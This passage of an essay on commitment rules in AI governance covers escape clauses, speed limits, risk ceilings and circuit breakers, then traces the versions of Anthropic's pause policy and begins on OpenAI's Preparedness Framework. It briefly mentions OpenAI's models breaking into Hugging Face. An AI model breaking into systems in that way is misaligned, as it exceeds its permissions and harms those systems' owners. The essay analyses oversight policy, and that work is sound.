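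A clause can also be too easy to invoke. Suppose that in the 60 percent of ordinary cases where the decision-maker feels any temptation, the temptation is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 6. The table counts the penalty for invoking the clause as a loss each time the laboratory incurs it.

| Price of using the clause | Ordinary cases in which the laboratory uses it | Value with 10% exceptions | Value with 20% exceptions |
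|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discretion) | 60% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 40% | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 30% | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| 6 | None | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| 10 | None | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 | None | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 40 or more (strict rule) | None | 5.0 | 0.0 |

If 10 percent of cases are exceptions, a clause with a penalty for use below about 2.8 is worse than no clause. The best penalty is 6, which is just enough to stop the laboratory from giving in to temptation. Setting the penalty 3 too low loses 3.2, while setting it 4 too high loses only 0.4, so a rule-writer who is unsure should err on the high side.

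The clause also affects who believes the rule. In the earlier example, the rival would join a pause only if it thought the chance of a real one was at least 62.5 percent. If exceptions make up 10 percent of cases, the laboratory pauses in 90 percent of cases when the penalty for using the clause is 10, 63 percent when it is 3, and 54 percent when it is 2, compared with 36 percent under discretion. A rule with an escape clause can therefore be quite credible if the penalty is set properly.

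But more credibility doesn't always make a rule more valuable. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank that makes the best binding plan it can, then gives in to the temptation to abandon it with a constant probability. Full commitment and pure discretion are the two extremes. If we apply this model to the laboratory, a strict rule that holds with probability *q* and otherwise gives way to discretion is worth 3.6 + 1.4*q* with 10 percent exceptions. With 20 percent, it is worth 3.2 − 3.2*q*, so every increase in credibility makes the outcome worse.

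The clause's price can separate exceptions from temptations only if the laboratory would pay more in the exceptions, and an emergency could upset that assumption. If temptations can be worth up to 12, the laboratory will pay the price of 10 in a tenth of the ordinary cases, and the rule's value falls from 8 to 6.2. The laboratory must also care about the harm of pausing wrongly. If most of that harm falls on a hospital's patients and the laboratory feels less than a quarter of it, paying 10 to keep the system running isn't worthwhile, and the clause goes unused when it is most needed.

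### Who holds the exit

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) puts the price on overruling somebody else. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to override the banker at a cost *c*. Let *L*(*x*) be the government's loss from a policy *x*, let *x*_B be the banker's choice, and let *x*_G be what the government would choose at that moment. The government overrides only if

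*L*(*x*_B) − *L*(*x*_G) > *c*.

If the loss grows with the square of the distance from *x*_G, at a rate *k*, the government won't overrule the banker for any choice within √(*c*/*k*) of *x*_G. In normal times the banker's preference is within that range, and inflation is lower than it would be under the government. After an extreme shock the banker's preference would be outside the range, so the banker moves towards the government's choice just far enough to avoid being overruled.

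The override therefore shapes policy without anyone using it. A safety board might work the same way if a chief executive could overrule it only by taking burdensome steps, such as publishing the reasons and notifying a regulator. The absence of overrides would not show that the power had no effect. But Lohmann's banker gives way because an extreme shock creates a real need for a different policy. A safety board would also give way if the company's commercial temptation became extreme, since the executive would then be just as willing to overrule it.

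Instead of charging for the exit, a rule can require a check of the reason for using it. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) models an agent who knows more than the principal about which action is best but is biased towards higher actions. The principal can pay for an audit that reveals the truth. If the audit is cheap enough, the best arrangement is a limit with an escape clause. For the laboratory, an audit that reliably exposed false claims would do better than the price of 10 if it cost less than 10 each time, because only genuine exceptions would be worth claiming.

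Because an emergency may leave no time for an audit, a rule could let the laboratory act at once and have an outsider check its claim afterwards, but it would then need to penalize false claims. It must also accept only reasons specific enough to check. Anthropic's first scaling policy allowed for loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency. Whether an emergency is extreme enough is harder to audit than whether a model was defending a hospital when the alarm went off.

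### When a simple limit is enough

Sometimes nobody can collect a price or check an excuse, and a rule can only forbid certain choices. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, work out what to forbid, using a person who plans how much to save. She will divide her money between *c*, which she spends now, and *k*, which she spends later. Her need for money now, θ, will become known only to her. In advance, she wants to maximise

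θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*),

where *U* and *W* measure the value of spending now and later. When the time comes, she instead maximises

θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*),

where β is at most 1. The smaller β is, the more she neglects the future. If outsiders could observe θ, a contract could fix the right amount for each level of need. Because they can't, any freedom to respond to a real need is also freedom to give in to temptation.

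The best rule always restricts those who claim the greatest need, by giving everyone above some level of need, θₚ, the same choice. A minimum level of saving, with complete freedom to save more, is the whole of the best rule if and only if

*G*(θ) = *F*(θ) + (1 − β)θ*f*(θ)

never falls as θ rises towards θₚ. Here *F*(θ) is the share of cases in which the need is θ or less, and *f*(θ) is the density of cases around θ. The condition fails where *f* drops steeply, meaning that one level of need is common and slightly greater needs are rare. It can then help to forbid a middle range of spending as well. People who would have chosen an amount in that range have to spend either less or more, and if *f* drops steeply enough, the gain from those who spend less outweighs the loss from those who spend more. When temptation is weak, almost any distribution meets the condition.

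When θₚ lies inside the range of possible needs, it satisfies

θₚ/β = the average of θ over all cases where θ is at least θₚ.

Suppose need is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. If β is 0.9, θₚ is about 1.23 and the limit restricts the person in 27 percent of cases. If β is 0.8, θₚ is 1 and the limit restricts her in half of cases. A modest bias therefore justifies a limit that binds quite often. At the top of the range, she wants to spend more than she would have approved in advance for even the greatest possible need, so leaving the choice to her there has no benefit.

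In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov (2013) corrected two other results in the original paper. They showed that the best rule can include a penalty that only wastes resources, even for people with the greatest need. In an earlier version, they use this to explain why banks and retirement plans charge penalties for early withdrawal. Many savers pay these penalties, mostly because they urgently need cash. The penalties work much like the laboratory's escape clause, since people give up something to show that their need is real.

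Amador and colleagues also apply their results to caps on government spending, where the administration in power values spending more than citizens do. A cap on how far a laboratory may scale up a system during an emergency is similar, because the laboratory knows more than the regulator about the case for continuing but also leans towards continuing. Below the cap, it can use its own judgment. This reasoning holds only if the bias always runs in that direction, since a cap does not stop a frightened security team from shutting down too much.

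### Limits that move with the evidence

A cap set years ahead may be too high or too low when the emergency comes. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a cap that moves. In their model, a firm scales up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad, and can't reverse the scaling. It learns by scaling up, which risks entrenching something dangerous, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The regulator knows no more than the firm and usually less. The firm is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains if the technology is good or suffers less of the harm if it is bad.

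At each date, the regulator sets a cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself using only its own information. The firm may go as slowly as it likes but may never exceed the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the firm privately learns and however strong its bias (within the class they consider). If even a risk-loving firm prefers to go more slowly, it must have learned something that makes slowing down good for society too. The regulator therefore loses nothing by letting the firm slow down.

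Their other main result is that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the moving cap is the only rule with this guarantee that is also time-consistent. This means the regulator could never switch to a rule that would do at least as well in every case it still considers possible and better in some. A regulator can therefore credibly announce the cap without binding itself to it, since it will have no reason to change course later. Kydland and Prescott's government, by contrast, needs to be unable to inflate.

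The model leaves out much of what makes AI regulation difficult. It assumes an infinite penalty for exceeding the cap, a regulator that shares society's aims, and no rival country outside the regulator's reach. The paper leaves open who should set the cap and how to enforce it. A regulator that can adjust the cap and is under the same pressure as the firm could raise it without good reason. So the result supports letting the cap change with new evidence, but only if someone other than the firm changes it.

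They also wrote that more powerful AI systems had not so far caused significant harm, and that the 2023 call for a pause now looked premature. Their paper is dated June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. An adaptive cap should respond to news like that, whereas a fixed cap would have been based on the earlier, calmer judgment.

### Promising a limit on danger and a limit on delay

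*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator that promises both that the danger from AI will never exceed a ceiling and that no advance will arrive more than a year late. The deadline is meant to stop a rival from overtaking. The regulator must commit to a rule before it knows how productive safety research is. A short delay greatly improves safety if the research is productive, but meeting the same ceiling takes far longer if it isn't.

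The scenario starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that beats top human experts at almost every cognitive task. This takes 18 months at full speed, so a year's delay gives the regulator 30 months. Danger is measured as a hazard, the rate at which an irreversible loss of control would occur. Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final model carries a hazard of 2.82 a month, which would mean a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month if it stayed at that level. The ceiling for three companies combined is 0.0492 a month, so safety research must reduce the hazard by a factor of about 57.

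The time *T* that this takes, in months, satisfies

*T* ≥ ln(*h*/*c*) / (*a* × *s*).

Here *h* is the final model's hazard, *c* is the ceiling, and ln is the natural logarithm, which is 4.05 for a factor of 57. The fastest possible rate of learning, *s*, is 0.236 a month, reached when all computing power goes to safety. The unknown is *a*, the productivity of safety research relative to the scenario's central estimate. If *a* is 1, the research takes at least 17.2 months. If *a* is below 17.2/30, or about 0.57, it takes more than 30 months, and no rule can satisfy both promises.

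A rule may exist above that level, and Gan constructs one that keeps both promises if *a* is at least 0.69. The laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety research for the first year. Its supply quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the original 18-month development path with an eighth of the total instead of half, and devote the rest to safety. For values of *a* between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan neither provides a rule nor shows that none exists.

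At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the central scenario. But customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have had over five years. If the regulator can rule out safety research being less productive than the central estimate, a gentler version reduces that loss to 4.1 percent. Better evidence about safety research therefore reduces how much customers lose when the promises are kept. Gan assumes throughout that the laboratory follows the rule, yet a company with no customers for that long would be enormously tempted to break it.

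A regulator who can't rule out low productivity in safety research must decide whether to fix the limit on danger or the length of the delay. With a ceiling on danger, the delay grows as productivity falls. One version of the ceiling leads to 12 months of delay at the central estimate, 25 if safety research is half as productive, and 52 if it is a quarter as productive. Rules that fix how laboratories use their computing power leave the schedule unchanged, but the danger varies. If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer operating dangerous models. In the same case, requiring the laboratory to do its research with older models raises the chance by 16.8 points.

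These figures have a weak basis. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gave the 18 months and the 75 percent as judgments in a worked example, along with the estimate that outside assessment of each company's risk would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. Gan derives the productivity of safety research by assuming that this outside assessment is equivalent to a 12-month pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. The constructed rule also depends on early research continuing to protect later models. If half of that knowledge is lost, the rule requires safety research to be more productive than the central estimate.

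A regulator could keep the monthly hazard within the ceiling and still permit almost all the danger it meant to prevent. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the scenario's figure for racing ahead. The 8 percent figure depends on the particular rule, which keeps the hazard well below the ceiling most of the time.

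### Triggers that change behaviour before they fire

In these models, a trigger or limit doesn't make the emergency more likely, but stock-market circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, suggest that a trigger can.

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300 index of large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell through both thresholds. It did so again on 7 January, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. That evening, after four trading days, the regulator suspended the rule and acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which investors hurry to sell before the rule closes the market and so push prices towards the threshold.

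*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, models how this can happen. Investors who are more willing to hold shares borrow to buy more of them. They can't sell during a halt, so bad news would leave them stuck with a risky position. As the price nears the threshold, they sell some of their shares, and the price comes to depend on more cautious investors, who will pay less. The circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold. The rule's credibility causes this harm, because investors who believe the halt will happen sell early even if nobody panics.

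American circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Each halt came after the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent and lasted 15 minutes. The index never fell to the next threshold, 13 percent, on any of those days, and the authorities kept the rule. One plausible reason for the difference from China's circuit breakers is the spacing of the thresholds. After the first halt, the American index had to fall another 6 percentage points to trigger a second, while the Chinese index had to fall only 2 more to close the market for the day. China's thresholds were also low for a market that had been very volatile the previous summer.

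The comparison between the two episodes is imperfect. Chinese investors were also worried about a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders, and in March 2020 the US Federal Reserve was intervening on a vast scale. Prices in China might have collapsed even without the circuit breaker. But the speed of the second halt on both days fits the model well.

An AI laboratory could respond to a trigger in a similar way. If a certain test result will stop all releases, a laboratory that expects to reach it soon has reason to release its model early or delay the test. Smaller steps, spaced well apart, would reduce the advantage of acting just before a threshold. Gan's ceiling does this by slowing development only as much as necessary. Regulators could also keep the exact threshold secret, making it harder to act before it is reached, but then outsiders couldn't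 tell whether anyone had followed the rule.

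## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic had a published rule requiring it to stop training or releasing new models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. Anthropic is not known to have paused under the rule before withdrawing it. Because Anthropic publishes every version of the policy, outsiders can see how the trigger, the required action and the exceptions changed over those 29 months.

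### How an if-then commitment works

The rule was an early if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute on international affairs. He calls the capability that triggers such a commitment a "tripwire".

His main example concerns advice on chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give a college-educated person without relevant expertise a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon with perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would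 be very unlikely to obtain them, because a thief could undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that can't do both should neither release nor keep the model. In practice, it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs.

Such a promise can appeal to people who disagree about how close the danger is. It offers protections if the danger comes soon, and people who think it is distant expect the promise to require little more than testing.

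But the testing is hard because developers can't safely let novices try to release a weapon with a model's help. They use substitutes instead, from laboratory exercises with harmless agents to biology quizzes. A model that fails an easy quiz is probably far from the tripwire, but passing doesn't show whether a model is near it.

Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could contain escape clauses letting a developer stop following its commitments if someone who ignored them was close to building a more capable model. He did not expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and hoped that regulators could begin to take over the framework in as little as two years.

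### The first version

Anthropic (2023) organised its policy around AI safety levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks designed to show early signs that it could replicate itself.

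Anthropic would test for these capabilities every three months and after each fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. The tests were supposed to trigger early, leaving a sixfold margin before the real danger. If a test triggered and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate, with three possible outcomes:

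- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write new tests, amend the policy and continue.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards existed.
- If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its executives would consider deleting them.

The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

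The rule's trigger and required action were unusually precise, but the rest of it was much looser. Anthropic judged its own tests, the policy set no penalty for a breach, and the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body.

The first version contained one exception. In an "extreme emergency", Anthropic "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, provided that AI would help stop it. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

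An ordinary competitor would not have met that description. In a footnote, Anthropic also said it would not lower a model's safety level because other companies' models were equally dangerous, since their danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose the same risk. In a later submission to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

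### A wider escape clause

The second version, in October 2024, stated the promise more strongly. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

It also made the promise easier to escape. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund quote a new footnote saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without "equivalent" protections. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the rival's conduct also had to pose a serious risk to the world, so that Anthropic's own models would add little to it. If it did lower them, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own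 systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

Using this escape clause could have alarmed customers and investors, because Anthropic would have had to publicly call its own products part of a serious danger. Nobody knows whether that risk was enough to prevent abuse, because Anthropic replaced the clause before using it. The clause also applied just when a rival was catching up or pulling ahead, when the commercial temptation to continue would be greatest.

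Some of the first version's precise numbers had proved hard to meet. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) lists several small departures found after the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, which its methods could not estimate with confidence. Anthropic judged that these departures had created no more than minimal risk. The second version lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

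Anthropic first put the rule to use in May 2025, when it activated its level 3 protections. That month it also narrowed the range of attackers they had to guard against. The security standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, along with any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it made the requirement easier to meet at about the time the requirement took effect.

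### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic removed the language implying that it would pause whenever it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It also now specifies safeguards only one level of capability ahead instead of two.

| Version | What Anthropic would do if safeguards fell behind | When it could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
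| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Not train or release the model | If a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay only if it had a highly capable model and a clear lead | In all other cases, after explaining its reasoning in a risk report |

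Several former requirements became recommendations for the whole industry. The most demanding is security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights. Another is that developers should make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will promote these standards but can't promise to follow them alone.

Anthropic still commits unconditionally to maintaining protections at least as strong as level 3 and to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It will also publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, though it does not treat the goals as hard commitments. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy can approve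 it.

The remaining promise to delay appears in an appendix. In version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay development and release if it has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

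The threshold for "highly capable" is high and can be met in two ways. Either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. If normal progress multiplied effective compute by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81. The old rule applied whether or not Anthropic was ahead, but the new one applies only while Anthropic can slow down without losing first place, which is when slowing down harms the company least.

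The revisions since February have not restored the old promise. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, dated 26 May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic did pause some higher-risk training in the summer of 2026, but because pausing is at its discretion, rivals and regulators have little to rely on in advance.

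### The case for withdrawing the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that one company's promise to pause could increase the risk it was meant to reduce, because the danger to society depends on every developer. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a firm facing a rival set on racing can do better by racing.

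A pause might still be worthwhile if it persuaded others to stop, but Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of version 3.0 that it lost confidence in that. It had expected that when its models reached a capability threshold, it could show governments and competitors clear evidence of danger. But when its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and the tests could not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Meanwhile, the US government had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules.

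The higher levels might also have been impossible to meet. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found the strongest security standard for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company bound to meet that standard before continuing would have had to stop for an unknown period. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

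Another argument is that a company has a strong reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if admitting it would force the company to stop. Williams and Freund report this as one of Anthropic's justifications, and Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, developed it at length.

A severe rule can make a company's statements less informative. Suppose a company values catching a dangerous model at 20 units. If it loses 2 units by declaring the threshold crossed, declaring is worthwhile once it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous. If a more severe rule raises the loss to 15, the company will wait until the chance reaches 75 percent. When the company says the threshold has not been crossed, outsiders can infer in the first case that it thinks danger is unlikely, but in the second case it may think the model is probably dangerous.

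Events just before the rewrite suggest that this was a real concern. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when releasing the previous model. Two weeks later it dropped the threshold. Outsiders had little means of checking the judgment about Opus 4.6, though none of this shows that it was wrong.

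These arguments are not equally strong reasons for changing course. Anthropic could have foreseen the problem of reckless competitors in 2023. In its footnote on other companies' models, it addressed a version of that problem and refused to treat it as an excuse, arguing that this would encourage a race to the bottom. It more plausibly learned only later how ambiguous the tests would be. In the first version, Anthropic admitted that evaluation was a young science, but the whole procedure relied on tests eventually showing whether a model had crossed the threshold.

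### The case that Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic's critics first cite how its employees described the promise. thezvi reproduces an early exchange in which someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the bolded sentence on the second page. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

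Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argues that Anthropic and its staff used the promise to dismiss critics and to recruit people who cared about safety. He says they also used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. If he is right, Anthropic benefited from the promise before it had to make any sacrifice in return, which fits the pattern of time inconsistency.

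Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, concedes that the first version's text and many employees' statements presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they proved to be. He calls this poor judgment that deserves criticism, and includes himself. But he disputes the claim about regulation. He argues that one reason to try if-then commitments voluntarily was to learn whether they worked before anyone wrote them into law, and that precise thresholds set years ahead turned out not to work well. Hubinger defends his earlier remarks more narrowly. He maintains that he said the policy drew clear lines but did not say that they would never move.

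The timing strengthens the critics' case. Thomas says that staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. That May, Anthropic published version 2.2, which still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. For about thirteen months, then, outsiders relied on a promise that people inside the company were discussing how to replace. The company had not yet decided to replace it, and thezvi reports that the board approved the change only very recently, but employees knew more than outsiders about whether the promise was likely to last.

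Much of this dispute is about accountability rather than whether Anthropic should have dropped the policy. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that it should never have published the policy and should answer for breaking its promise. If companies can break promises without consequence whenever those promises prove unwise, reputation can't make promises credible, because almost any promise that is hard to keep will look unwise to its maker when it has to be kept. Karnofsky worries that if critics punish every retreat, companies will keep bad rules or never make ambitious ones.

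Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn, but TIME reported that it was dropping the central pledge of its main safety policy. The visible consequences were bad headlines and a loss of trust among people who follow AI safety closely. The harm from these is hard to measure, but the company evidently preferred it to keeping the rule.

### How GovAI's reviewers weighed it

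Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, falling behind its competitors. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something in exchange. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow.

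In exchange, Anthropic mainly offered information. Its risk reports cover some models that it uses only internally, and in them it must explain why it decided to proceed. Williams and Freund know of no other leading developer that does this in a structured way. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

But they also think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, releasing one without adequate safeguards would have drawn intense scrutiny. A real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved others to act. If Anthropic instead reports that the risk is too high but justifies releasing the model anyway, that will not have the same effect. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some may treat the change as permission to weaken their own. Anthropic also still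 sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

They suggest modest remedies. Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. It could also campaign harder for regulation, since its own argument implies that only regulation can solve the problem. These promises would have been easy to keep, which makes it harder to blame competition for their absence.

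The loss of the pause troubled the reviewers less than it troubled others because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to carry it out. So even sympathetic specialists had doubted the promise while it was still in force.

### How companies kept their promises to the White House

Anthropic's record looks better when compared with the rest of the industry's. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on subjects such as testing models, securing their weights and reporting their limitations. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the 16 companies had kept their promises.

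The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. For each company and indicator, two of them independently looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Their two scores matched in 363 of 480 cases (75.6 percent), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 52 percent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 83.3 percent, Google scored 80 percent, and Apple came last with 13.3 percent. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 42.5 percent for the eight that signed two months later.

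Scores varied even more between commitments. Every company received credit for reporting its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models. The average score for securing model weights was only 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero and none had a perfect score. Anthropic was among the three highest, meeting two of the three indicators.

These scores measure disclosure, and a company with excellent security might reasonably keep the details secret. The scoring could also be generous. Companies that made no audio or images received full credit for labelling them, and a company could get credit for a step that fitted a commitment even if it undermined that commitment in other ways. The study can't show whether any company behaved differently because of its promise.

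It also did not test promises like Anthropic's pledge to pause. The White House commitments covered ordinary good practice, most of which didn't require a company to give up a product or a lead. If companies published evidence of keeping only about half of these commitments, outsiders had little reason to assume they would keep a promise that required a much greater sacrifice.

### Three readings of the record

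Nobody has shown that Anthropic broke its promise in the strict sense, which would require the trigger to occur and Anthropic not to follow the rule. Anthropic says that it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, and that the situation it fears, in which it would pause while others raced ahead without strong protections, has not yet arisen. The promise lapsed in anticipation of pressure. Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Anthropic itself cites the political climate. For a rival or regulator that had relied on the promise, this differs little from breaking it, because a promise that disappears as its trigger approaches gives no more protection than a broken one.

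The texts support in part another reading, that the promise was always conditional and version 3.0 only made the conditions plain. Anthropic could amend the policy from the start, and every version before 3.0 contained or inherited some exception. But the exceptions grew broader. The first required something like a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe. The second required a rival to have reached a dangerous threshold, or be about to, without equivalent protections. Now Anthropic may reach a threshold first and continue, unless it has a clear lead. As Williams and Freund describe the change, Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not match them, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it is clearly ahead. A reader of the 2023 text could not have predicted this from its emergency exception.

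The policy seems to have worked as a forcing function (a deadline that makes people do what they would otherwise postpone) for some safeguards but not others. To meet the level 3 standard, Anthropic developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It activated the protections in 2025 without being certain they were required. Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, and with helping shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

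Most of this evidence comes from the company, and nobody can observe what it would have built without the policy. Other developers introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons, so Anthropic might have done so anyway out of commercial caution or fear of regulation. Still, it acted as one would expect if breaking the promise would do it real but modest harm. Anthropic met the level 3 standard at what it calls reasonable cost, but changed the policy when the next standards might have stopped the company altogether.

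The new roadmap relies on the same motive without the threat of a pause. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of its goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Both goals were easy, so meeting them is weak evidence that embarrassment alone can force a company to do something difficult. thezvi doubts that it can, and puts more hope in stands a company takes at the time, such as Anthropic's in its dispute with the US Department of War, than in stands it promises to take later. He has also said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

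The promise might have been worth more if Anthropic had made it slower to change. The current policy requires the company to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. If any weakening had to wait a year after publication, employees, regulators and competitors could have relied on the promise for at least that year and would have had time to respond before it ended. But Anthropic would also have been stuck for a year with requirements it had come to think harmful, while its models were changing every few months.

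## What OpenAI and Anthropic did when incidents came in 2026

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause about five months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI still had a promise in force to stop developing any model that reached a certain level of danger until the company had specified adequate protections. It made that promise in April 2025, when it had no such model, and the rule first came close to applying in the summer of 2026.

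### What OpenAI had written beforehand

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. It deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of capability has two thresholds, High and Critical.

A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

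| Level | Before release | During development |
|---|---|---|
| High | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Security controls. In cybersecurity, also safeguards against the model acting on its own, before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | The same | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, even if OpenAI never plans a release. Until OpenAI has specified what would meet a Critical standard, it halts further development |

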